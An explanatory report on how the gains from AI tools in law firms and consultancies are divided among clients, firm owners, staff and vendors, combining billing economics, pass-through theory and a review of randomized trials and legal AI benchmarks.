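# Who captures AI productivity gains in professional services, and why it matters

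## How professional firms charge, and how a time saving is divided

Law firms, consultancies and audit firms, which economists group together as professional services, sell the time and judgment of trained people. Their main cost is people, and for a long time the amount of work a client bought was nearly the same as the number of hours spent on it.

AI systems that search, summarise and draft text have loosened that link. In controlled experiments, lawyers and consultants using these systems have finished many tasks faster and done some of them better. When a contract review that used to take 20 hours takes 14, the value of the six hours saved may go to the client who pays the bill, the partners who own the firm, the staff who do the work, or the company that sold the software. In *The AI Dividend*, Nguyen, the chief executive of a company that sells contract-review software, argues that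 clients may fairly ask what happens to their bill when ten hours' work takes two. The answer depends a good deal on how the firm charges.

### Partners, staff and the hourly rate

Most law firms are partnerships. The equity partners own the firm and divide its profit among themselves. Associates are salaried lawyers who work below them. Many firms also have non-equity partners, who rank below the equity partners and have the title without an owner's share of the profit. Large consulting and audit firms have a similar hierarchy, though a few consultancies are listed companies with outside shareholders.

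The profit comes largely from the salaried professionals below the partners. Clients pay much more for an associate's hour than it costs the firm, and the partners keep the difference. The number of salaried professionals per partner is called the firm's leverage. If a partner has four associates who each bill 1,800 hours a year at $600 an hour and cost the firm $300 an hour, their work brings in $2.16 million a year more than it costs, before counting the partner's own billing. The Am Law 100, the hundred US law firms with the highest revenue, took in $178.95 billion in 2025, with profit per equity partner of $3.59 million, according to LawFuel's *2026 Am Law 100* (2026). Firms are also relying more on this structure. In the second quarter of 2026, non-equity partners worked more hours relative to equity partners than at any time since late 2018, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's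 *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), a quarterly index of law firm finances.

An hourly rate has several layers. The standard rate is the firm's list price. The worked rate is what the client and the firm agree for a particular matter, usually after a discount. Then come write-offs: a partner strikes hours from the bill before sending it, or the client declines to pay for some of them. The share of the value that survives is the realization rate. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026), which draws on the accounts of 184 US firms, puts the average standard rate at more than $1,000 an hour in the Am Law 100 and around $600 elsewhere. Firms in that sample collected about 90% of the value of their time at worked rates. (Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to lawyers, so its accounting data deserve more trust than its advice on what firms should buy.)

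### Fixed fees, contingency fees and how common they are

Under hourly billing, the client bears the risk that the work takes longer than expected. A fixed fee, or flat fee, shifts that risk to the firm, which receives the same sum whether the job takes ten hours or thirty. With a contingency fee, common in American injury claims, the lawyer takes an agreed percentage of whatever the client recovers, and nothing if the client loses. Thomson Reuters' *The new economics of AI-powered legal services* lists some rarer arrangements: subscriptions for continuing advice, fees tied to a business outcome, and contracts that explicitly split the savings from AI between firm and client. Consultants more often quote a price for a whole project, but they tend to calculate it from a team size, a number of weeks and a daily rate, so the price still depends on time.

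According to Thomson Reuters, about 90% of corporate legal spending still goes through standard hourly arrangements. LexisNexis' *2026 Trends Report* (2026), based on invoices companies paid for work done in 2025, similarly finds that alternative fee arrangements, which depart from plain hourly billing, average 8.3%. They are much more common in employment work (27% of matters) and intellectual property (22%).

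Small law firms also bill mostly by the hour. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports an analysis by the payments company 8am of billing at more than 60,000 mostly small and midsized firms in the first half of 2026. It found that 47.7% of the firms billed only by the hour and 10.3% only by flat fee. The rest mixed the two, with flat fees on a quarter or fewer of their invoices. The kind of work explains most of the variation. Flat fees made up 87.7% of invoices at traffic firms and 64% at immigration firms, against 10% at business and corporate firms and 6.7% in civil litigation. A lawyer can price a speeding ticket in advance because the work is limited, whereas the work in a lawsuit depends on what the other side does. These data show no sign that AI is pushing small firms towards flat fees. The flat-fee share of all invoices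 fell from 16% to 15% over the year, and in immigration it fell by more than four points.

### A service the client cannot fully judge

Hourly billing may survive partly because clients find it hard to judge the quality of professional work. A company can count the hours on an invoice, but it usually cannot tell whether a 40-page memorandum was better than a 15-page one would have been, or whether a settlement was the best on offer. In *The billable hour is a trust contract. AI just broke the terms*, Alarie (2026) describes the billable hour as a stand-in for something harder to measure.

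Economists call such work a credence service because the buyer cannot fully judge its quality even after receiving it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), the standard survey, traces the term to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. A later review, Balafoutas (2020), gives lawyers, doctors, and car mechanics as examples of sellers. The expert both diagnoses the problem and sells the remedy, and may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the customer needs (overtreatment), or do the cheap job and charge for the expensive one (overcharging).

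The problem a customer is most exposed to depends on what they can check. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's example, a car owner who can see only that the car runs again can be overcharged. One who asks to see the replaced parts can confirm that the repair took place, though perhaps not that the car needed it. A dishonest mechanic would then have to carry out an unnecessary repair to make the extra money.

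The same reasoning applies to a lawyer with an AI tool. A firm that does a job in 14 hours and bills 20 is overcharging, which professional rules forbid. A firm that spends the six freed hours on refinements the client did not need is overtreating, and nobody outside the firm is likely to notice. A fixed fee removes both incentives but gives the firm a reason to do too little, since every hour it leaves out adds to its profit. According to Thomson Reuters, most corporate clients do not know whether or how their outside firms use generative AI, which makes it hard for them to bargain for a share of the savings.

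Knowledgeable buyers do better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were. A multinational with its own legal department is in something like the physician's position, unlike a person going through a divorce. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that price competition alone can keep experts honest, but only if customers are alike, taking the diagnosis to another expert is costly, and the customer can either verify the work or hold the expert liable for doing too little. In legal work, switching experts after the diagnosis is often costly, but clients differ widely. They can also only partly verify the work or hold the lawyer liable, because a lost case is weak evidence of bad lawyering.

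### Twenty hours become fourteen

Four groups can capture a gain, which here means ending up better off in money or quality once prices, wages and volumes have adjusted. Clients can gain through lower bills or better work, the firm's owners through higher profit, and staff through higher pay, shorter hours or more interesting tasks. The vendor gains to the extent that its price exceeds the cost of supplying the tool.

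Suppose a matter takes 20 hours at $600 an hour, so the client pays $12,000. Staff cost the firm $300 an hour, or $6,000, which leaves $6,000 for partners and overheads. Now suppose AI cuts the time by 30%, to 14 hours, and the tool costs $200 for the matter.

If the firm bills by the hour and keeps its rate the same, the bill drops to $8,400 and the client gains $3,600. The firm saves $1,800 in staff cost, pays the vendor $200 for the tool and is left with $4,000, which is $2,000 less than before. Under a fixed fee of $12,000, the client gains nothing and the firm gains $1,600. A contingency fee divides the time saving the same way as a fixed fee, because the client's percentage doesn't change. The two fees differ when AI improves the work. If a stronger brief adds $3,000 to the award and the lawyer's share is a third, the client gets $2,000 of the increase.

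An hourly firm can reach the fixed-fee result by raising its rate 43%, to about $857 an hour, so that 14 hours cost the client the old $12,000. The average large firm's worked rates rose 7.0% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). At that pace, a 43% rise would take a little over five years, and inflation and salaries would absorb part of each year's increase. But the firm needs only about $743 an hour to earn its original $6,000, and at that rate the client still saves $1,600. At any rate between the two, both the firm and the client are better off than before.

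The example so far assumes that the firm pays only for the hours it uses, as it might with contract lawyers, but associates draw a salary. If the firm keeps its hourly rate and the six freed hours go unsold, it saves nothing on staff and loses $3,800, which is $3,600 in fees plus $200 for the tool. If other clients buy those hours at $600 each, it loses only the $200.

| How the firm charges | Client's gain | Firm pays only for hours worked | Salaried staff, six hours idle | Salaried staff, six hours resold at $600 |
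|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 an hour, unchanged | $3,600 | −$2,000 | −$3,800 | −$200 |
| About $743 an hour | $1,600 | $0 | −$1,800 | +$1,800 |
| Fixed fee of $12,000, or about $857 an hour | $0 | +$1,600 | −$200 | +$3,400 |

*Change from the original 20-hour matter. The last three columns show the firm's gain or loss.*

The idle-hours column matters because, even with a fixed fee, the firm gains nothing until it sells the freed time or employs fewer people. Selling the time is hard if the saving is general, because a firm that needs 30% less time for every matter has to find 43% more matters to keep the same staff busy. It may be quite easy if the saving is limited to a single matter or one department.

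Staff have no column, but where the firm pays them by the hour, its $1,800 saving is $1,800 they no longer earn. Under the unchanged rate, the gains and losses (client +$3,600, firm −$2,000, vendor +$200, staff −$1,800) sum to zero, because payments only move value around. The tool created six hours of a lawyer's time, freed for other uses, minus whatever the vendor spent on supplying the tool. The lawyer could also spend those hours on the same matter, for example on extra analysis. The client would then pay $12,000 as before and get higher-quality work, if the extra analysis was worth having.

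Two of the example's simplifications affect the firm's loss in opposite ways. The first is that the client pays for every hour. Associates' realization averages 85.6%, and Thomson Reuters suggests that AI can eliminate inefficient hours that firms were already writing off. If the client had been paying for 85.6% of the original 20 hours, the old bill was $10,272. If the client now pays for all 14 hours, the firm's loss shrinks from $2,000 to $272. This is the best case for the firm, since clients will presumably still dispute some hours.

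The other is the $300 hourly staff cost, which assumes that pay and benefits for lawyers and other fee earners take half of revenue. At the average firm they take about 32%. With a staff cost of $192 an hour, the firm would lose about $2,650 instead of $2,000, because it loses a larger margin on each hour it no longer bills. Partners who rely on leverage, meaning profit from non-partners' hours, therefore lose income when those hours fall. *Exploring the Impact of AI on the Economics of BigLaw* (Brown, MacEwen and Stanton, 2024) quotes a model from the Legal Value Network, an industry group, in which partner hours fall by 5% and non-partner hours by 20%. Revenue drops 13% and profit margins drop 7%. The model is a forecast and assumes that firms don't change how they bill.

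### What competition does to the price

The example assumed a change in the rate, but in a market, competition helps to set the rate. Economists measure the result by pass-through, the share of a change in sellers' costs that shows up in the price. The standard source is Weyl and Fabinger's *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (2013), and their 2012 draft sets out the derivations. Their analysis uses a tax on each unit sold. An AI tool that lowers the cost of each matter works like such a tax in reverse.

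For a competitive market the formula is

pass-through = 1 / (1 + demand elasticity / supply elasticity)

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which clients cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which firms expand what they offer when the price they receive rises by 1%. The result comes from finding how far the price must move for the quantity clients want at the price they pay to equal the quantity firms offer at the price they receive, which is the client's price less the tax. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 2, pass-through is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. If firms can expand without limit at the same cost per matter, pass-through is 100%.

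The side of the market that responds less to price gets more of the gain. Brown and colleagues describe demand for big-firm legal work as insensitive to price, because a company facing a lawsuit has to hire lawyers. Under perfect competition, these clients would get nearly all of the savings. They hardly buy more when the price falls, so firms that can now do more work undercut each other for the same matters.

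The formula holds when no firm can influence the market price, the cost change affects all firms equally, and the change is small. For a large change, an average over the range replaces the formula. If only one small firm has the tool, the market price does not move, and that firm keeps the saving until its rivals catch up.

At the other extreme, a monopolist's pass-through also depends on the curvature of demand, meaning how quickly clients' responsiveness changes as the price moves. With a straight-line demand curve and a constant cost per matter, pass-through is exactly one half. In the example, the cost of a matter falls by $1,600, from $6,000 to $4,400, so a monopolist would cut the bill by $800, to $11,200, or $800 an hour for the 14 hours.

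The firm and its clients together gain more than $1,600, so "half" does not mean that they split that amount equally. Weyl and Fabinger show that a monopolist bears the full amount of a small cost increase and that consumers also lose. With a cost reduction, the firm gains the full amount and clients also gain. The extra value comes from work that clients could not previously afford. If demand follows a straight line that fits the example, the firm gains about $1,700 and clients about $850 for each matter the firm used to sell.

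The result depends heavily on the shape of demand. If clients respond to a 1% price rise by buying 2% less, whatever the starting price, the monopolist charges twice its cost at every level of cost. Pass-through is then 200%, and the bill falls by $3,200, to $8,800. Keeping the hourly rate at $600 has a similar effect, because that is also twice the staff cost of an hour. The bill falls by $3,600 on a cost saving of $1,600, a pass-through of 225%. The familiar worry that AI must ruin hourly firms therefore depends on a larger price response than either the competitive formula or the straight-line monopoly would produce. This is a reason to expect hourly rates to rise, though not necessarily to $857.

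Real firms fall somewhere in between. In one textbook model, a few identical firms each decide how much work to take on. With straight-line demand and constant costs, two firms pass on two thirds of a cost saving to clients, and four firms pass on four fifths. But professional firms also negotiate with clients one at a time, and the formulas leave out the credence problem. A client who does not know that the work took 14 hours has little reason to ask a rival what it would charge for 14 hours.

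Three rival answers to who captures the gain follow from these mechanics. The first is that firms keep most of it by raising their rates, keeping fixed fees unchanged and selling the freed hours to other clients. The second is that clients receive it through bills for fewer hours, competition between firms and work they bring in-house. The third is that AI vendors take it by charging more and more for tools that every firm feels it needs.

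## Experiments on lawyers' speed and quality

All three answers depend on the assumption that AI produces a gain worth dividing. The best evidence on the size of that gain comes from randomized trials, which randomly assign who may use AI on a task, so the users are not simply the more eager or more capable lawyers. Two trials led by professors at the University of Minnesota Law School measured time and quality on realistic legal work. Their participants were students, and the AI systems they tested are now old.

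### The first trial, with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 with students and new graduates of the researchers' school. The target was 60 participants, and 59 finished. Everyone first watched about two hours of training videos, then did four tasks of the kind junior lawyers get: a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a housepainter, a page of an employee handbook, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergen warning. One group had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for the complaint and the contract and worked unaided on the other two. The second group did the reverse.

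The students recorded their own time and received a flat payment. Their instructions were to imagine a fee-sensitive client and to stop once they would be comfortable handing the work to a supervisor. The professors then graded each piece without knowing who wrote it or whether the writer had used AI.

| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4.0 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
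| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Handbook page | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

GPT-4 saved a statistically significant amount of time on all four tasks. Its effect on quality was small. Only the contract improved by a statistically significant amount, about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. When the students ranked the tasks by how useful GPT-4 had been, the order matched the ranking by change in grade, although they hadn't seen their grades.

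The four savings average 22%, the figure that *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) quotes. Total time matters more to a firm that bills by the hour, and it fell by only 19%, from 512 minutes without AI to 415 with it, because the longest task had the smallest saving. The earlier example, in which 20 hours became 14, assumed a 30% saving. Of the four tasks, only contract drafting had a saving that large.

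The flat payment also gave students a reason to finish early that hourly billing does not give lawyers, so the result may not carry over fully to practice. Choi and colleagues raise this concern but reply that competition and client pressure limit how long a lawyer can spend on a task. That reply is weaker where the client cannot tell how long the work should take. The trial measured the time lawyers could save, and the saving on actual bills may be smaller.

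The trial is now out of date as a measure of AI. The version of GPT-4 that the students used returned an error if they pasted in more than two or three pages, so they had to feed it cases in pieces, and several complained that this slowed them down. Partly for this reason, Choi and colleagues regarded their estimates as a lower bound.

### Did the weakest students gain the most?

If AI brings weaker lawyers close to the level of stronger ones, an effect called skill compression, clients have less reason to pay extra for the stronger ones. Choi and colleagues reported skill compression in quality on the two tasks where GPT-4 helped most, the complaint and the contract. They did not find it in speed, as slow and fast students saved roughly the same amount of time. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) reported a larger effect in an earlier experiment with law school exams.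 Students at the bottom of the class gained about 45 percentile points from GPT-4, while those at the top lost about 20.

Results like these depend heavily on how the researchers measure skill. The obvious method is to sort people by their score on a task they did without AI, then see who improves most with it. But a single score reflects luck as well as skill, since a student may have slept badly or happened to know nothing about allergens. On average, the lowest scorers had worse luck than the rest, so they would move closer to the average on the next task even without AI, an effect called regression to the mean.

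Suppose that skill accounts for half of the variation in grades and luck for the other half. A student who scores a full point below average on the first task would then be expected to score half a point below average on the second. If everyone uses an AI tool on the second task that adds 0.2 to every grade, the weak student will seem to gain 0.7 points and a student who started a full point above average will seem to lose 0.3, even though the tool helped both equally. Choi and Schwarcz acknowledged limitations in how their exam experiment measured this effect.

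A comparison group solves most of the problem if the researchers sort both groups by the same baseline. Luck then flattens the relationship between first and second scores by the same proportion in each group, so any difference between the groups must come from something else. A noisy baseline would then make skill compression look smaller than it is.

In their 2023 trial, Choi and colleagues tested how well students' grades on an unaided baseline task predicted their grades on other tasks, done with or without GPT-4. Among students who wrote the complaint unaided, each extra grade point on the baseline task was associated with 0.66 of a point more on the complaint. Among those who had GPT-4, it was associated with only 0.16 of a point more. For the contract, the figures were 0.56 without GPT-4 and 0.19 with it. Being a good student appeared to matter much less once everyone had the tool.

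However, the two groups had different baselines. Students who wrote the complaint unaided had also written the contract unaided, so the contract served as their baseline. For students who wrote the complaint with GPT-4, the baseline was the handbook page and the memo. The comparison works only if those two tasks are as good a guide to skill as the contract, which Choi and colleagues openly assume. Their own results are evidence against this assumption. Unaided grades for the contract and the complaint predicted each other fairly well, with slopes of 0.56 and 0.66, but the slopes for the handbook and the memo were 0.01 and 0.29. A baseline that predicts little produces a flat line whether or not anyone uses AI, so some or possibly all of the apparent compression may come from the choice of tasks.

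Skill compression may still be real, since a trial with consultants at Boston Consulting Group also found larger gains among weaker performers. But the 2023 trial is poor evidence that it happens among lawyers. Better evidence would require several unaided tasks per person, or a measure of skill from outside the experiment.

### A tool that searches and a model that reasons

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of system that came after GPT-4. Vincent AI, from the legal research company vLex, looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them (retrieval-augmented generation). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, worked through a problem in steps before answering and had no legal database to consult.

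In October 2024, 127 upper-level students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each completed two assignments with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024) describes the design. The researchers divided the students into three groups and rotated the tools, so that each assignment had students in every condition. Law professors scored accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five scores to measure quality. The students again reported their own minutes. The researchers registered the study in December, after the experiment had ended, so the registration did not commit them to their outcome measures in advance. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study. OpenAI and vLex provided free access but no money.

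Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the assignments on which each tool improved quality. Ballard's *Beyond the Hype*, which surveys such tests for an audience of Oregon business lawyers, adds the results for output per minute.

| Assignment | Quality with Vincent AI | Quality with o1-preview | Output per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a client | Higher | No clear gain | Higher |
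| Memo for a partner | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Analysis of a complaint | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Motion to combine lawsuits | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Letter disputing or defending a non-compete clause | No clear gain | Higher | Higher |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain | No clear gain |

*"Higher" means a statistically significant increase over students without AI.*

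The legal technology site LawNext reports the effect sizes from the 2025 working paper. Time spent fell on five of the six assignments, by 14% to 37% with Vincent and by 12% to 28% with o1-preview. Each tool raised quality on four assignments, Vincent by 8% to 15% and o1-preview by 10% to 28%. The time savings are similar to GPT-4's, but the consistent improvement in quality is new.

In 2023 AI helped most with the contract, but in 2024 the only contract, a non-disclosure agreement, was the one assignment where it did not help. Ballard points out that students received a template for the agreement and nothing comparable for the other five assignments. A good template already does much of what an AI draft would do. Law firms have templates for a lot of their routine work, so AI may improve on current practice there by less than a trial that starts from a blank page would suggest.

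Both tools improved clarity, organization and professionalism, and o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three assignments. Accuracy rose with o1-preview on the analysis of a complaint, where everything the student needed was in one document, but fell with Vincent on one assignment. This is awkward for clients who cannot fully judge legal work, because they can easily see clarity and organization but have to take accuracy on trust.

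The graders also counted hallucinations, meaning invented cases or facts. They found 3 in work done with Vincent, 11 with o1-preview and 4 without AI. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 assignments, so even o1-preview's rate was about one for every 23 assignments. The difference between three and four is far too small to show that Vincent is safer than an unaided student, but the counts do suggest that retrieval reduced hallucinations to about the level found in work done without AI.

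### Why output per minute looks so large

In the published article, Schwarcz and colleagues lead with statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gave separate ranges, 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. These figures are several times larger than the time savings, so using them to forecast shorter bills would be a serious mistake.

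Productivity here means the quality score divided by the number of minutes. If a tool raises quality by 28% and cuts time by 28%, productivity rises by 78%, because 1.28 divided by 0.72 is 1.78. Those are o1-preview's largest improvements in quality and time on any assignment, yet the result is well below 140%. The same calculation for Vincent gives 83%, against a reported maximum of 115%.

The rest probably comes from averaging individual rates. If two students both score 5, one in 20 minutes and the other in 100, their rates are 0.25 and 0.05 points per minute, which average 0.15. But together they earn 10 points in 120 minutes, or 0.083 per minute. Averaging individual rates gives a lot of weight to anyone who finishes very quickly, and AI makes very quick finishes more common.

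The scale is also a problem, because a memo that scores 5 instead of 4 is better but doesn't represent 25% more output, and no client would pay for it on that basis. Under hourly billing, the client gets the benefit of better work unless the firm can use it to justify a higher rate or win more business. A newer trial with about 100 students, mainly about whether AI use harms learning, found that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

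### Trials with practising lawyers

In the largest trial with working lawyers so far, the economist David Autor and six Google researchers followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Some of the lawyers had an AI drafting assistant. Independent attorneys scored the lawyers' work on benchmark tasks without knowing who had the assistant. It raised draft quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and by 0.38 after 90. If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure would move a lawyer from the middle of the group to about the 65th percentile.

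The gain did not fade once the novelty wore off, a possibility the student trials could not test. However, only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole programme. If those who found the tool useless were more likely to drop out, the measured gain would be too high. Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool.

Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved their drafts more than senior lawyers did, according to a Korean-language summary, PyTorchKR's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). This is firmer evidence of skill compression than the 2023 trial provides, because years of experience do not depend on how well someone did on one day. At the end, everyone reviewed a draft without AI, and the pattern reversed. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not, while juniors showed no average gain.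 Only 24 juniors took that test, seven of them in the comparison group.

Legal aid lawyers represent people who cannot pay, so they have no billing incentive to work slowly. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people working in legal aid up to two months' access to paid AI tools. A randomly chosen subset also received "concierge support", with office hours and examples from colleagues. By the end, 90% reported higher productivity and 75% intended to keep using the tools. Participants mostly used the tools for low-risk work such as summarising documents, producing first drafts and translating legal language into plain English.

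The 90% figure is weak evidence because everyone had the tools, leaving no comparison group without AI, and the lawyers judged their own productivity. According to Law360's *Study Sees Promise For Gen AI Tools In Closing Justice Gap*, only a quarter of participants described the increase as medium to high. In the randomized part of the study, which is more informative, people who received support had better outcomes on a range of measures than those who received only the software. A firm that buys licences but gives its lawyers no training or support may therefore see smaller gains than the trials report, since the students in both Minnesota trials were also trained.

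### What AI systems can do on their own

A second kind of evidence comes from tests of AI systems working without a lawyer. These tests are cheaper to repeat than trials, so they keep up better with the technology. Ballard summarises two from 2025, in which Vals AI, an AI evaluation company, compared AI tools with practising lawyers. In February, at least one legal AI tool beat the lawyers on four of seven tasks, including summarising documents and analysing transcripts. The lawyers did better at marking up contracts and searching company filings, and the two sides tied at building a chronology. In October, on 200 research questions, three legal tools scored 76% to 78%, ChatGPT 74% and the lawyers 69%. The questions on which the lawyers did better usually called for judgment or for combining the law of several jurisdictions.

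Scores like these give credit for a partly correct answer. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from Vals AI, uses a much stricter standard. Practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions, each with a list of items that a correct answer must contain. The lists average about nine items. The AI system can search the web and case law for up to three hours, and it passes only if its answer meets every item on the list and every source it cites checks out. The best of thirteen models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of the questions. With partial credit, the same answers scored 85.4%.

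Most of that gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If an answer has an 85% chance of meeting each of nine requirements, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.85⁹ chance of meeting all nine, or 23%. Opus did better than 23% because its mistakes cluster, with several on one question and none on another. As systems approach completeness, a modest improvement in the typical answer can produce a large jump in an all-or-nothing score. Raising the chance per requirement from 85% to 95%, for example, would raise the share of perfect answers from 23% to 63%.

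Across all the models, about 41% of failures missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of answers, the model met every requirement but cited a source that was invalid or did not match the authority named. Average performance ranged from 44% in health law to 15% in family law, and performance was lower on questions that involved reconciling conflicting authorities.

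Harvey, a legal AI vendor, has a benchmark that applies the same standard to longer assignments based on the documents of a client matter. In October 2026 the leading model fully passed about a quarter of its tasks, according to Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*. (All three work for micro1, which publishes competing benchmarks, but Vals AI ran this evaluation.)

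These systems are far more capable than the version of GPT-4 that had trouble with three pages of text. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools and asked for an immediate answer, Opus passed only 8.7% of the questions, so most of its ability came from finding and reading the law. The thirteen models all date from February to June 2026, and newer ones probably do better. The Minnesota trials therefore likely understate the time a lawyer would save on the same tasks with a current system, though how much depends largely on the time spent checking its output.

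### Checking, liability and whole matters

An answer on Legal Research Bench cost about $3 with Opus. At that price, the firm's savings depend mainly on how long a lawyer takes to check the draft. If 43% of answers are fully correct and nothing indicates which ones, the lawyer has to check them all.

The times recorded in the Minnesota trials include the students' own checking, but not the time a supervisor would then spend reading the work. On the complaint, GPT-4 saved 39 minutes, worth about $390 at $600 an hour. If a partner at $1,200 an hour then spent an extra 15 minutes looking for invented cases, that would cost $300. Schwarcz, who worked on both trials, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026) that in many contexts reviewing and correcting AI work has been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.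 *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that when experienced public defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, with relevant briefs loaded into it, 66% of the answers had problems.

How much an AI tool helps depends heavily on its design. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for court staff who review debt cases in which the defendant never responded. For each legal requirement, it gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting passage in the case file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. Gains were largest on requirements that involved a long search through documents. Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and others with 206 law students who read legal complaints.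 AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the relevant passages in the original text, but careful readers have to check a summary against the whole document.

Practising lawyers have more reason than students to check AI output, because a lawyer who files an invented case risks a court sanction and a malpractice claim, while a participant who submitted one lost part of a grade. The State Bar of California has also issued guidance that lawyers must review and correct what generative AI produces. Lawyers will spend some of the time they save on this extra checking, and how much probably depends on the stakes. A firm might glance over an AI draft of a routine letter but check every line of a brief in a billion-dollar lawsuit.

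The trials also provide little evidence about senior work. Both Minnesota trials used assignments that a first- or second-year associate might receive. Choi and colleagues expected AI to be less useful for negotiating complicated deals or writing high-stakes briefs. Legal Research Bench excludes strategy, negotiation and advising clients because its questions must have answers that attorneys can agree on. The patent trial is a partial exception, since it included experienced lawyers doing skilled drafting.

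Finally, none of the trials followed a matter from beginning to end. Besides documents, a matter includes phone calls, meetings, hearings and waiting for the other side. If drafting and research take up half of a 20-hour matter and AI cuts that half by 25%, the matter takes 17.5 hours. To bring it down to 14 hours, AI would have to cut the drafting and research by 60%. Current systems may manage that on some matters, but the largest average saving on any assignment in the two Minnesota trials was 37%.

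## Experiments on consultants' speed and quality

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in a trial nearly six times the size of the patent lawyers' trial. They used GPT-4, which was also used in the first Minnesota trial, so the results have aged in the same way. But the consultants also faced a situation that the legal trials did not set out to test, in which a capable AI system gives a professional a wrong answer.

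*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. It came out as a working paper in September 2023 and was published in peer-reviewed form in March 2026. Some widely quoted figures from the working paper are higher than those in the peer-reviewed version.

### Three groups and two kinds of work

The participants were junior volunteers, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after about half an hour of training on it. An honest effort counted towards the annual bonus. The bottom 5% lost that credit, and the firm named the top 20% to their supervisors.

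About half the participants (385) worked on launching a new shoe. The other 373 advised the head of a fictitious company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers had tested both assignments on GPT-4 and adjusted them so that it would do well on the shoe assignment and badly on the brand assignment.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe launch** | | | |
| Average grade (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
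| Share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Grade for coherence (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Three of the nine researchers worked at the consulting firm, which also collected the data. The firm advises clients on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though the result on the brand case was unfavorable to AI.

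### The shoe launch

The shoe launch consisted of 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas for an underserved sport, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. On average across the two groups given GPT-4, consultants completed 12.2% more tasks and reached the last one 25.1% sooner. These two figures largely measure the same gain, because people who work faster get further in a fixed time, so adding them together would double-count much of it.

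The last task was to outline a 2,500-word article, and participants could not leave early, so they worked on it until time ran out. They therefore used the time they had saved to do more work in the same hours, as they would on a consulting project with a fixed team and deadline.

Business students graded the answers without knowing who had used AI. The GPT-4 group's grades were 29.9% higher than the control group's, and the trained group's were 33.9% higher, an average of about 32%. The 40% figure often cited for the trial comes from a 2023 BCG article.

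Percentages like these depend on how generous the grader is. When the researchers had GPT-4 grade the same work, it gave the control group 7.1, while the students had given it 4.4. AI raised grades by about 1.3 points when GPT-4 graded and 1.4 when the students did, but because GPT-4 gave the control group a higher grade, its 1.3 points were a gain of only 17% to 19%.

To check whether fluent writing had simply fooled the students, the researchers also hired people with experience in shoe design. These experts graded all 18 tasks and found an even larger improvement, of 36% to 39%. But when they rated individual shoe ideas for creativity alone, the ideas from AI users scored only 12% to 14% higher. GPT-4 may have helped more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them.

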